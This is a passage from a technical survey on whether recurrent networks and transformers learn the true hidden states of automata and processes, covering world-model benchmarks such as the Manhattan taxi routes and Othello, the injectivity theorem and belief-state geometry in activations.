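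One of the simplest examples is the Even Process, in which ones between two zeros always come in even numbers. The best predictor needs to know only whether the number of ones since the last zero is even or odd. A network with a single unit could track this exactly with the update

hₜ₊₁ = xₜ(1 − hₜ).

A 0 resets the activation to 0, and a 1 switches it between 0 and 1. Trained LSTMs came close to the best possible accuracy on this process but did not reach it.

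Over all 798 processes, the LSTMs' accuracy averaged 21.5% below the best possible, compared with 4.2% below for logistic regression on the last few symbols. Reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks with fixed random weights and a trained output layer, did best, at 1.8% below. A method designed to infer small probabilistic automata can recover processes like these almost every time from much less data, although it has the advantage of searching only among such automata.

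Marzen and Crutchfield attribute the LSTMs' poor accuracy to overfitting. An overfitted network might make different predictions after two equivalent histories because they happened to have different continuations in the training data. It might also fail to distinguish two inequivalent histories. Both mistakes lower accuracy, and Marzen and Crutchfield did not examine the activations to determine which occurred.

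High accuracy would not prove that a network distinguishes the causal states either. If the next symbol is 1 with probability 0.6 in one state and 0.9 in another, the best guess is 1 in both, so a network could merge the two states without losing accuracy on that symbol.

A follow-up, *Complexity-calibrated benchmarks for machine learning reveal when prediction algorithms succeed and mislead* (Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield, 2024), used 100 much larger automata, most with around 240 states. In processes of this kind, even the last 15 symbols often leave considerable uncertainty about the current state, so good prediction requires distinguishing long histories. LSTMs with 110 units now outperformed the reservoir computers but still made about 50% more errors than the minimum. The minimum error rate for such automata is typically near 25%, so the LSTMs' error rate was roughly 37%. These networks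 failed to use some differences between histories that matter for prediction, although larger networks might have done better.

### Learning states from reward

For parity and the 500 languages, every training string came with a correct answer. An agent that learns from reward gets much less information. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tests whether such an agent learns the state of a hidden automaton. The agent chooses the symbol at half the steps, and the environment draws it at random at the rest. The agent sees all the symbols but not the automaton's state. Its only reward comes at the end, if the automaton is in an accepting state.

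The agents were GRU networks with 128 units. A GRU trained to predict the correct state did so perfectly on the benchmark tasks, even on strings four times as long as those in training. If the state cannot be recovered from an agent's activations, the cause is therefore probably how the agent learned rather than a lack of memory.

Allchin scored a linear probe by its gain in accuracy over always guessing the most common state, as a fraction of the largest possible gain. For two equally common states, a probe with 80% accuracy scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. An automaton failed the test if its average score over five training runs was below 0.5.

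The results depended strongly on whether the automaton was a permutation automaton, in which no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. The parity automaton qualifies because a 1 swaps its two states and a 0 leaves both in place. The aaa machine does not, because a b takes three of its four states to the initial state.

| Type of automaton | Number tested | Failed the probe test |
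|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 |
| Other | 50 | 20 |

A nonlinear probe gave almost the same classification. The automata were random and not minimized, so some could have contained equivalent states, which an agent has no reason to distinguish. Allchin therefore also scored the probes after merging states with the same best actions and the same chance of success at every remaining length. No classification changed, so most of the failures probably involved histories that mattered for the task.

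One possible cause is that random symbols hide the effect of early choices. In the parity task, one random symbol after the agent's choice makes an even and an odd final count equally likely. If the agent ignores later symbols, an early choice affects its expected reward only if the agent controls every later step. With ten steps left, the chance of that is about one in a thousand. An agent that tracks the parity can correct it later, but it first has to learn this from the same weak signal.

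Agents rarely earned high reward when the probe could not recover the state well. Among the 106 automata that failed the probe test, agents reached at least 85% of the best possible success rate on only two. On one task, by contrast, the probe recovered the state well, but the agent reached only 41% of the best possible success rate.

More informative observations helped. In a task that required counting modulo five, Allchin added a symbol that revealed the current state on 10% of steps and was random on the others, and trained the agent to predict this symbol as well. This agent achieved 93% of the best possible success rate, and the probe was as accurate as it was for an agent trained to predict the true state directly. With the same observations but without the extra prediction task, the success rate was 90% and the probe was somewhat less accurate.

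### Keeping states separate on long strings

Even a network that has learned the right states can lose them as small errors build up. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, show that this is a particular problem for affine networks, whose update has the form

hₜ = A(xₜ)hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ).

The matrix A and the vector b depend on the symbol but not on the previous activation. Several modern recurrent models, including Mamba, have this form.

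Consider a string that returns every state of the automaton to itself, such as 11 in the parity task. Let c and c′ be the network's activations for two states, and let M be the matrix that the network applies over the whole string. If both activations also return exactly to themselves, then

M(c − c′) = c − c′.

A network that tracks parity can fail to correct an error in the direction from one state to the other. For example, it could represent the two parities by 1 and −1 and multiply the activation by −1 whenever it reads a 1. If noise moves the activation from 1 to 0.8, later multiplications change its sign but don't restore its magnitude to 1, so further errors add to the first.

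A nonlinear update can correct such errors. Suppose the network updates its activation h to tanh(2h) after reading a 0 and to tanh(−2h) after reading a 1. The two parities correspond to activations of about 0.96 and −0.96. If noise moves the activation from 0.96 to 0.8, reading two zeros brings it to 0.92 and then to 0.95.

Chung and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 60 symbols and recorded the longest test length, up to 1,000, at which accuracy was at least 90%. The tasks were parity, counting modulo six, and tracking the order of three objects as symbols rearrange them. The table shows the best two-layer version of several models. The gate in the token-gated network depends only on the current symbol, so the network's update is affine. The gate in the state-gated network also depends on the previous activation.

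| Model | Update | Parity | Modulo six | Order of three objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Affine | 60 | 60 | Failed in training |
| Negative Mamba | Affine | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Token-gated network | Affine | 700 | 400 | 1,000 |
| tanh network | Nonlinear | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| State-gated network | Nonlinear | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Some affine networks stayed accurate well beyond the training length, which is expected if their errors were small and grew slowly. Chung and colleagues measured this growth by dividing the average spread of activations within a state by the smallest distance between the centers of two states, both measured by their effect on the output layer. A ratio above 1/2 means activations are typically far enough from their own center to be confused with a neighboring state. For affine networks tracking the order of three objects, the length at which the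 ratio crossed 1/2 predicted the length at which accuracy failed.

These failures began when the activations for equivalent histories drifted apart. The drift did no harm while the states were still well separated, but eventually it carried some activations closer to the wrong state than to their own. All three tasks are permutation automata, so no symbol resets the state and lets the network erase the accumulated error. Chung and colleagues also added noise to the activations partway through a string. The tanh and state-gated networks strongly reduced the resulting error while keeping the states apart. The affine networks either amplified the error or shrank all differences between activations, including those that separate the states.

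## Testing equivalence through a model's outputs

Researchers can test whether a model treats two histories alike without examining its activations. They choose two histories that are equivalent under the task's rules, append the same continuations to both, and compare the model's outputs. If the outputs differ, the model's internal state must differ after the two histories. That state is the activation hₜ in a recurrent network and the whole key-value cache in a transformer.

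Two different histories almost always leave a transformer with different caches. A failed test shows that the difference affects later outputs. A passed test gives little information about the activations, as in the earlier example of a network that solves parity by counting ones modulo four.

### Why next-token accuracy is not enough

Vafa, Chen and colleagues developed scores for this kind of test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They assume that a known DFA determines which sequences are valid, such as legal games or drivable routes. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in the continuation a probability above a threshold ε. The model recovers the DFA if, after every valid history, it accepts exactly the valid continuations.

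A model that accepts exactly the valid next tokens after every valid history also recovers the DFA. But a model that is almost always right about the next token can still be very far from recovering it. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game called cumulative Connect-4. Players take turns dropping disks into seven columns, which hold n disks each, until the board is full. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is valid if its column has room.

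A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 can only make an invalid move if some column is full. With n = 1,000, each column can contain 0 to 1,000 disks, so the share of states with no full column is (1,000/1,001)⁷, or about 99.3%. In those states, every move the model predicts is valid, even though it ignores the board.

Next-token tests miss this because most pairs of states can be distinguished only by long continuations. If two states match except that the first column is empty in one and contains one disk in the other, the shortest distinguishing continuation has 1,000 moves.

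### Interior and boundary

The interior of a pair of states is the set of continuations that are valid from both. The boundary is the set of continuations that are valid from the first state but not the second, and that are either in the interior or empty once their last symbol is removed.

In the aaa language, the boundary from the state after the empty history to the state after the history a contains only aa, which is valid after the empty history but completes aaa after a. The interior is infinite, since it includes every valid continuation that starts with b. In the other direction, the boundary is empty because every continuation that is valid after a is also valid after the empty history.

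A model has its own boundary for any two histories u and v, made up of the shortest continuations that it accepts after u but not after v. Vafa and colleagues compare this with the true boundary in two ways:

- **Boundary recall** is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after u and rejects after v.
- **Boundary precision** is the share of the model's boundary that is truly valid after u and invalid after v.

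Suppose a model's boundary for the empty history and a is {aa, ba}. Only aa truly distinguishes the two histories, and the boundary includes it, so recall is 100%. The boundary also includes ba because the model wrongly rejects ba after a, so precision is 50%.

The distinction scores are the average precision and recall for pairs of histories that lead to different states. The compression score uses pairs that lead to the same state. For these pairs the true boundary is empty, so a pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise. Neither kind of score means much alone. For example, the uniform Connect-4 model treats all histories alike, so it has a perfect compression score but a distinction recall of zero.

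Computing a model's whole boundary would take too long, so Vafa and colleagues sample 30 continuations after one history and check whether the model also accepts them after the other. The pair fails if any token's probability is at or below the threshold, which makes the test strict for long continuations. If each continuation has 50 tokens and each token independently has a one in a thousand chance of failing, about 22% of pairs will pass.

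### Taxi rides in Manhattan

The main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each labeled with one of eight compass directions. Each training sequence gave a taxi ride's origin and destination, then the direction of every move, then an end token. Each state of the DFA pairs a current intersection with a destination, so there are about 21 million states.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on each of three kinds of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths with random traffic delays, and random walks. The transformer for shortest paths had 89 million parameters, and the other two had 1.5 billion each. The table gives their scores with ε = 0.01. The next-token score is the share of top predictions that were legal, and the probe score is the accuracy of a linear probe for the current intersection.

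| Training routes | Next token | Probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with delays | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The next-token scores are rounded, and none of the models was perfect. The first model found the true shortest path for 97% of new origin-destination pairs. The random-walk model passed every compression test when the continuations had only one token, but only half of those with full continuations.

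The first two models have low recall partly because of their training data. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, so it would also reject many continuations in the true boundary. This doesn't explain their low compression scores, since two routes to the same intersection with the same destination have the same best continuations.

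Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm followed each route on the real map and added a false street only when the model made an illegal move. For the random-walk model, the resulting map had streets labeled northwest that led east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they took valid routes and changed directions at random, at the model's error rate. These routes gave a map much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

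The first model's errors led to many more invalid routes when it had to take detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its moves with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% of moves replaced, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still completed 97% of its routes with half of its moves replaced, and 74% with three quarters replaced. The 74% figure fell to 51% when the replacements were the legal moves to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

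### Othello and logic puzzles

The difference between kinds of training data was even larger for the board game Othello. Li and colleagues had earlier trained one transformer on championship games and another on synthetic games. The championship model had a compression score of 0% and a distinction recall of 27%, compared with 98% and 100% for the synthetic model. When 10% of moves were replaced with random legal ones, only 5% of the championship model's games were valid, compared with 97% of the synthetic model's.

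Championship games rarely contain bad moves, so training on them does little to teach a model the difference between a bad move and an illegal one. Synthetic games and random walks cover many more of the legal possibilities.

Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models from 2023 and 2024 on puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements still possible after statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". The models solved between 77% and 100% of puzzles with a unique solution. But when two sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, the same model often gave different answers about which further statements were allowed. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but had a compression score of 21%. The highest score was 53%, for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, although Vafa and colleagues write that no model exceeded 40%.

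The researchers gave the models each further statement in a prompt, and the models reasoned in writing before answering. A failure could therefore come from a mistake in that reasoning rather than from how the model represented the earlier statements. All eight models are also far behind current ones, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

### The acceptance threshold

A language model gives every token some probability, so these scores require a threshold. As with the borders between fixed intervals of probability, a tiny difference can then decide the result. Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds in a smaller run, with these results for the random-walk model:

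| ε | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 79% | 100% | 97% |
| 0.000001 | 99% | 99% | 11% |

They conclude that the model is incoherent at every threshold. That is true if coherence requires perfect scores, but at ε = 0.0001 the model is much closer to the true map than its main compression score of 50% suggests. The conclusions were similar when they accepted a model's most likely tokens instead of using a fixed threshold, and the random-walk model was again the best overall.

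In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) consider the threshold ad hoc and avoid it by testing only whether a model's chosen move is legal. They call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every valid history. Their method requires a rule for which moves are legal but not a DFA, so it also works for tasks that no finite automaton can describe.

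Researchers trained 24 chess models and tested each against several adversaries. The strongest adversary always chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. Every model could be made to play an illegal move, so none was sound. This adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a model trained to predict the next token in 10 million random games, even though the models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games.

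Random data was not clearly better here. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, the same adversary succeeded in only about 39% of games that began with ten moves from the training data, but in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves. The model's apparent soundness therefore depended partly on staying near positions like those in its training data.

Soundness differs from equivalence. A model could always make legal moves and still play differently after two move orders that lead to the same position. A single illegal move also doesn't show whether the model failed to merge equivalent histories, merged inequivalent ones, or tracked the position incorrectly in some other way.

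### Re-examining the taxi model

A low compression score is similarly ambiguous. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reran the original benchmark on the three taxi models and got compression scores of 10%, 5% and 52%, close to the original results. For each intersection, they then averaged the random-walk model's activations over many rides that passed through it, and used these averages to identify the current intersection on new rides.

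They inspected 146 pairs of equivalent histories, of which 94 failed the compression test. In every pair, the activations at the end of both histories indicated the correct shared intersection. The failures therefore did not come from the model placing the two taxis at different intersections by the end of the histories.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to the continuations. They kept 60 pairs of 12-move histories fixed and changed only the destination. Here are the results for four of the seven distances:

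| Moves to destination | Median continuation | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 moves | 0.06 | 98% |
| 21–30 | 72 moves | 0.27 | 82% |
| 46–60 | 86 moves | 4.45 | 40% |
| 61–99 | 85 moves | 9.18 | 17% |

Both histories still gave the correct intersection in 419 of 420 cases. The compression score falls by more than half between the two farthest groups of destinations, even though their continuations have almost the same length, so length alone can't explain the decline. The model seems to stop tracking its location correctly late in a ride when the destination is still far away, which almost never happened in its training data. In a related run, about 28% of the sampled continuations included an illegal move, and such a continuation passes only if the model also accepts that move after the other history.

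This changes what a low score means, but the original inference still holds. If the model accepts a continuation after one history and not after the other, its caches must differ in a way that affects its outputs. Even if the same intersection can be read from both activations, they can differ in other ways. The compression score reflects both such differences and the model's general tendency to lose track of its position.

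The reconstructed map has a related weakness. Vafa and colleagues built it from routes between random pairs of intersections, which were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. On such routes, the model reached its destination 81% of the time and made an illegal move 8.5% of the time. They also got an incoherent map when they drew pairs from the training distribution, but they used 50,000 routes for that map instead of 6,400, which gave rare errors more chances to add false streets.

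A high compression score can also be misleading. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller model that scored 40% after only 200 training steps, when it completed fewer than 2% of rides without an illegal move. The model was often wrong in the same way after both histories.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Teoh and colleagues reported 65% for their taxi model without the extra training objective and 71% with it. Beckmann and colleagues got 52% and 56% using the original benchmark code. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, found that predicting several tokens ahead also draws together histories that share a future, but can encourage illegal shortcuts.

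### What a model learns from a few examples

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test how a model learns instead of comparing continuations. They give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on a small set of histories with these labels. They then check its predictions for other histories and repeat the process with new labels. A model that relies on the states should predict the same label for two histories in the same state, and its predictions for different states should often differ. A separate score measures each property, with 0 for an uninformative model and 1 for a perfect one.

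In one task, a marker moves left, moves right or stays in place on a line of five positions. Every trained model always predicted legal moves, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for treating identical states alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart, while the LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. Training a transformer on games did not help on Othello, where it scored 0.70 and 0.62, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for a transformer that started the labeling task with random weights.

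The models tended to group states with the same legal next moves. On the line, the three middle positions all allow the same moves, so a model that grouped states this way would confuse them, which is the mistake of merging histories by their next symbol alone. The grouping can be partial, though. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model's activations were more similar for intersections with the same legal moves, but each intersection could still be identified from them almost perfectly.

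Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer that predicted the orbits of planets almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces, its predictions implied a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the failure to the training setup. Transformers did learn the Newtonian model when the setup gave them smoother spatial representations, more resistance to accumulating errors and a focus on recent positions.

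Fine-tuning changes the network, so these tests measure which distinctions a model can easily use for a new task. A model could produce the same continuations for equivalent histories and still learn new labels without using the state those histories share.

### Usefulness without exact recovery

Computing the compression and distinction scores also requires knowing the true automaton. Without it, there is no independent way to choose equivalent histories or decide which continuations are valid. The true automaton can be known for a street map or a board game, but not for ordinary text. Vafa and colleagues say their main limitation is the restriction to DFAs, and they expect the same ideas to extend to richer settings.

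Exact recovery is also a very high standard. Balogh and Jelasity cite Gold's result that no method can learn every regular language exactly from valid examples alone, whereas later work shows that generating only valid sequences is possible in principle. A model can be useful without meeting either standard. For example, the taxi model found 97% of shortest paths.

How much the errors matter depends on what people use the model for. The shortest-path model would poorly serve a driver who sometimes misses a turn, since random changes to one move in a hundred spoiled almost a third of its routes. The random-walk model failed half of its compression tests but could handle far more disruption, so for navigation its detour results are more informative than its compression score.

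## How transformers represent equivalent histories

Comparing a transformer's outputs after two equivalent histories shows whether it treats them alike, but not how similar its activations are. In the one-number parity network, equivalent histories produce identical activations. A 2025 theorem shows that they produce different activations in almost all transformers with smooth components, although the activations can still be very close. Other research uses belief states to predict how the activations should be arranged, then looks for that arrangement in trained networks.

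### The injectivity theorem

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different histories almost surely give a transformer different last-layer activations at the last position. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random weights at the start of training. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The vocabulary is finite, and so is the maximum length of a history.
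- Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.
- The starting weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent, with step sizes between 0 and 1.
- Every component is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it near every point.

The argument relies mostly on the last assumption. For two fixed histories, let D(θ) be the squared distance between their activations when the network has weights θ. D is real-analytic, and a real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. So if the activations differ for one choice of weights, they differ for all weights outside a set with no volume. If the histories differ in length or in their last token, we can choose weights that make the activation encode only the last token and its position. Otherwise, we can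 choose weights that make an attention head attend to the first position where the histories differ.

Random starting weights have zero probability of giving two different histories the same activation. This holds for all pairs of histories at once because there are only finitely many. Each training step updates the weights by a real-analytic map, which cannot flatten a region of possible weights into a set with no volume, so training doesn't make different histories share an activation either.

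A small change to the parity network is enough to break exact merging. With the update |h − x|, the histories 1 and 111 both give an activation of 1. With |1.001h − x|, they give 1 and about 0.999.

The theorem doesn't cover networks with ReLU units, because the argument fails for max(0, θ), which is zero for all negative θ without being zero everywhere. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers. An activation of 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers has at most 2³²,⁷⁶⁸ possible values, but there are more than 2⁵⁰,⁰⁰⁰ histories of 3,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, so some of these histories must share an activation.

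Collisions seem to be very hard to find. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of texts in models from six families, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two texts' activations was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They also tried every possible next token after the ten texts with the closest activations, and again found no collisions. From GPT-2's activations, they reconstructed 20-token texts perfectly. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) reports recovering 97.5% of 10-token texts with a different search method. Both methods use the activations at every position, so they don't show that anyone can recover a text from a single activation.

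These results rule out only identical activations, which are one of the four ways a network could respect an equivalence. The activations after equivalent histories could still be very close, or differ only in directions that don't affect later computation. The collision tests don't address this, because randomly chosen texts are hardly ever equivalent. Suppose the activations after equivalent histories were always 0.01 apart, and those after inequivalent histories at least 10 apart. The theorem would still hold, and any reasonable clustering method would merge exactly the right histories.

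### Belief states in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from known hidden Markov models. For every possible history, they calculated the belief state b, the probabilities of the hidden states given the symbols so far. They then fitted a linear map from the activation a to the belief,

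b ≈ Wa + c,

by minimizing the squared error. The transformers had four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a maximum history of ten symbols.

The main example was the Mess3 process, which has three hidden states, each with its own symbol (A, B or C). At each step, the process stays in its hidden state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol of its new hidden state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two symbols with probability 0.075.

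An observer who has seen nothing gives each of the three hidden states a probability of 1/3. After an A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A changes it to about (0.97, 0.01, 0.01), while a B changes it to about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Each belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state. Each symbol maps the whole triangle into a smaller region near one corner, and further symbols repeat this inside the smaller regions, which produces a fractal.

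Shai and colleagues found the same fractal in a two-dimensional projection of the last layer's activations, with an average squared error of about 0.0004. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the fit remained good when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to histories, the fitted map sent every activation to the center of the triangle, so the regression can't produce the fractal from unrelated data. But untrained networks can also do well on belief probes, so the improvement during training is more informative than a good fit alone.

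Mess3 can't show whether the transformer stores more than it needs to predict the next symbol. The probability that the next symbol is A is about 0.114 + 0.659 × b(A), where b(A) is the current belief in A's hidden state. The three next-symbol probabilities therefore determine the belief.

### Different beliefs with the same next symbol

In the Random-Random-XOR process (RRXOR), two histories can have the same next-symbol probabilities without being equivalent. The process emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. Suppose an observer knows that a new group of three has just begun. Whether the first bit is 0 or 1, the second is random. But the next two bits are 11 with probability 1/2 if the first bit is 0, and cannot be 11 if it is 1.

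RRXOR has 36 belief states, and many of them share their next-symbol probabilities. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the fitted beliefs matched distances between the true ones with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-symbol probabilities with an R² of only 0.31. The transformer had thus preserved distinctions that don't affect predictions of the next symbol but do affect predictions of later ones.

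Shai and colleagues found no good fit in any single layer and got one only by concatenating the activations from all layers. The last layer only has to encode the next-symbol probabilities, so it can drop other distinctions between histories. Clustering last-layer activations could therefore easily merge inequivalent histories.

The joined vector also makes fitting easier, because it has at least 256 numbers and there are only 1,046 possible RRXOR histories of up to ten symbols. Shai and colleagues present their cross-validation and shuffling tests for Mess3, so the RRXOR fit is less secure. Transformers also don't have to store beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite one that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts RRXOR perfectly without a linear belief geometry.

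### How attention builds the geometry

Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, while an attention layer combines all positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a one-layer transformer handles this on versions of Mess3. They found that attention approximately computes

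r = π + Σₛ (P(S | zₛ) − π),

where π is the belief before any symbols, and P(S | zₛ) is the distribution over the current hidden state given only the symbol at position s. Each symbol thus adds its own correction, as if the others were absent.

Older symbols give less information about the current hidden state. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other two hidden states, a symbol's correction to the estimate of the current state is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step. With x = 0.15, this factor is 0.55, and the trained network's attention weights fell at this rate almost regardless of the input symbols.

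Adding separate corrections only approximates Bayes' rule. In the version with x = 0.15 and a probability of 0.6 for the matching symbol, a long run of A's should bring the belief in A's hidden state to about 0.82, but the sum approaches 0.93. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the fractal after the attention layer differed from the correct one and was close to what the formula predicts. The MLP then transformed it into the correct one.

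If x is above 1/3, the factor is negative, so evidence for a hidden state at one step is evidence against it at the next. Attention weights can't be negative, and a transformer with one attention head did worse on such processes. A transformer with two heads solved the problem by using one head for even distances and the other for odd distances, with the two heads making corrections in opposite directions.

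The number of dimensions needed for a joint belief about several processes grows quickly with the number of processes. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent sources, three of them Mess3 processes, so that each token encoded one symbol from each source. A joint belief about all five needs 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, down from about 100 before. When noise made the separate beliefs insufficient, the transformers still learned about 10 dimensions first and added more later only if the noise was strong enough.

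This is some of the best evidence that transformers give equivalent histories similar activations. The beliefs accounted for most of the variance in the activations, so histories with nearly the same beliefs must have had fairly similar activations. A successful probe alone would not show this, because most of the activation could still contain unrelated information. The experiment has the same limitation as Mess3, because each source's next-symbol probabilities determine the belief. It also suggests that a single list of abstract states is often the wrong description, since five independent automata with three states each would need 243 states as a single machine.

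### Larger models and ordinary text

Nobody can write down the hidden Markov model behind English, so researchers working with text need other ways to determine what probabilities a model should assign to the hidden states. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) generated 400,000 short texts with the language model Gemma 2 2B, adding one of eight SAE feature directions to its activations at each token. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbors on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on these texts.

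A linear probe predicted the correct beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. But a probe on a control network reached 0.41 on the same texts, although that network was trained on texts that jumped between all eight directions at random. Most of the fit therefore came from traces of the current direction, and only about 0.08 came from learned information about which directions follow each other. Consistent with this explanation, the probes did equally well on both networks before the first change in each text. The average activations for the eight directions also showed traces of the ring, and the true circular order fitted them best out of 2,520 possible orders.

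In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave an existing model, Llama 3.2 1B, lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, its predictions closely followed the distribution. Two long lists with the same mean and spread are nearly equivalent, even if they have few numbers in common. As the mean varied from 300 to 700, the activations followed a smooth curve rather than forming separate clusters.

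Moving an activation in a straight line from the average for a mean of 300 toward the average for a mean of 700 made the predictions too spread out at the halfway point. Following the curve through the averages for intermediate means worked better. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that linear descriptions are often inadequate for beliefs, but the curve is compatible with a linear encoding of probabilities. In such an encoding, the halfway point represents the average of the two normal distributions. Each has a standard deviation of 100, but their average has two peaks, a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224. The normal distribution with a mean of 500 would therefore lie off the straight line, and the normal distributions would form a curve.

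*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searches for belief states in Gemma 2 9B, where no hidden variable is known in advance. Levinson grouped SAE features with related directions and looked for groups whose activations filled a triangle or tetrahedron. If such a shape represents a belief, a point's position in it should predict the next token better than any single feature. This was true for five of 13 promising groups on at least one of two samples, and for none of three random groups. With only three random groups, all would still fail about 23% of the time even if they passed as often as the promising ones. One of the five, apparently related to grammatical person, also had the highest score when Levinson used it to steer the model's text, but a random group scored almost as high. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and the evidence for belief states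 is much weaker in large models than in small ones.

### Why next-token training can leave gaps

As in the earlier example of matching the first symbol, a transformer can predict well without a complete summary of the history at each position. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some distributions, a perfect next-token predictor's last activation can be insufficient to predict the rest of the sequence.

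This is only an existence result, and the injectivity theorem makes it less alarming. Hu and colleagues count an activation as a belief state if some function, however complicated, could generate the right continuations from it. In almost every transformer that the theorem covers, the activation determines the entire history, which in turn determines the probabilities of all continuations. Nearly all perfect predictors among these transformers therefore meet the definition. But the activations for two histories might differ only slightly, or in a way that is very hard to decode. A more useful test is whether the network's own later computation can use the activation as a summary of the history.

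Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, studied small transformers on an artificial programming task. A description specified a function and a "language" of tokens for writing its output. They blocked attention to the description and tried to set the function and language by editing what the network had stored at a few later positions. This worked in 99% of trials when attention reached only eight tokens back. A transformer with unlimited attention predicted equally well, but the edits worked in only 9% of trials. Even without edits, it could perform the task from the later positions in only 8% of trials.

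Real language models may store more information at later positions than this toy transformer did. Christensen and colleagues also blocked attention to the task description in 26 language models after the models had read it, and the best coding models still often wrote programs that passed all the tests.

Hu and colleagues change the training objective to force a complete summary. Their Belief State Transformer has one encoder for the history and another, which reads backward, for a later part of the sequence. From the two resulting vectors, it predicts both the token right after the history and the token right before the later part. If these predictions are exact, the vector for the history u must be sufficient. For three remaining tokens, one can write

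P(x₁x₂x₃ | u) = P(x₃ | u) P(x₂ | u, x₃) P(x₁ | u, x₂x₃).

Each factor is the probability of the token before a known ending, so one can compute it from the vectors for u and for that ending.

The Belief State Transformer was tested on graphs in which several paths start at the same node and the network must write the path to a given goal. With d paths, ordinary transformers found the right one at most 1/d of the time, because they had learned to choose the first step at random and then follow the only path available. The Belief State Transformer solved all three kinds of graphs. However, it needs two encoders and trains on many pairs of histories and endings, and Teoh and colleagues found that it trained more than three times as slowly as their own method.

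### Predicting the next activation

Teoh and colleagues call their method Next-Latent Prediction. With q as the small network that predicts the transformer's next activation, the full loss is

L = L_token + λ₁ L_activation + λ₂ L_output.

L_token is the usual loss for next-token prediction, and λ₁ and λ₂ are positive weights. The other two terms use predicted activations up to d steps ahead, starting with

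ĥₜ₊₁ = q(hₜ, xₜ₊₁), ĥₜ₊₂ = q(ĥₜ₊₁, xₜ₊₂).

L_activation averages a penalty on the error between each ĥ and the transformer's actual activation h. The penalty is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. L_output is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the next-token probabilities computed from ĥ differ from those computed from h.

Training treats the actual activation as a fixed target. Otherwise the transformer could reduce the error by making all its activations alike and therefore easy to predict, but they would then be useless.

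As noted earlier, the activation h is a sufficient summary of the history u if q and the next-token probabilities p are exact. For the continuation ab,

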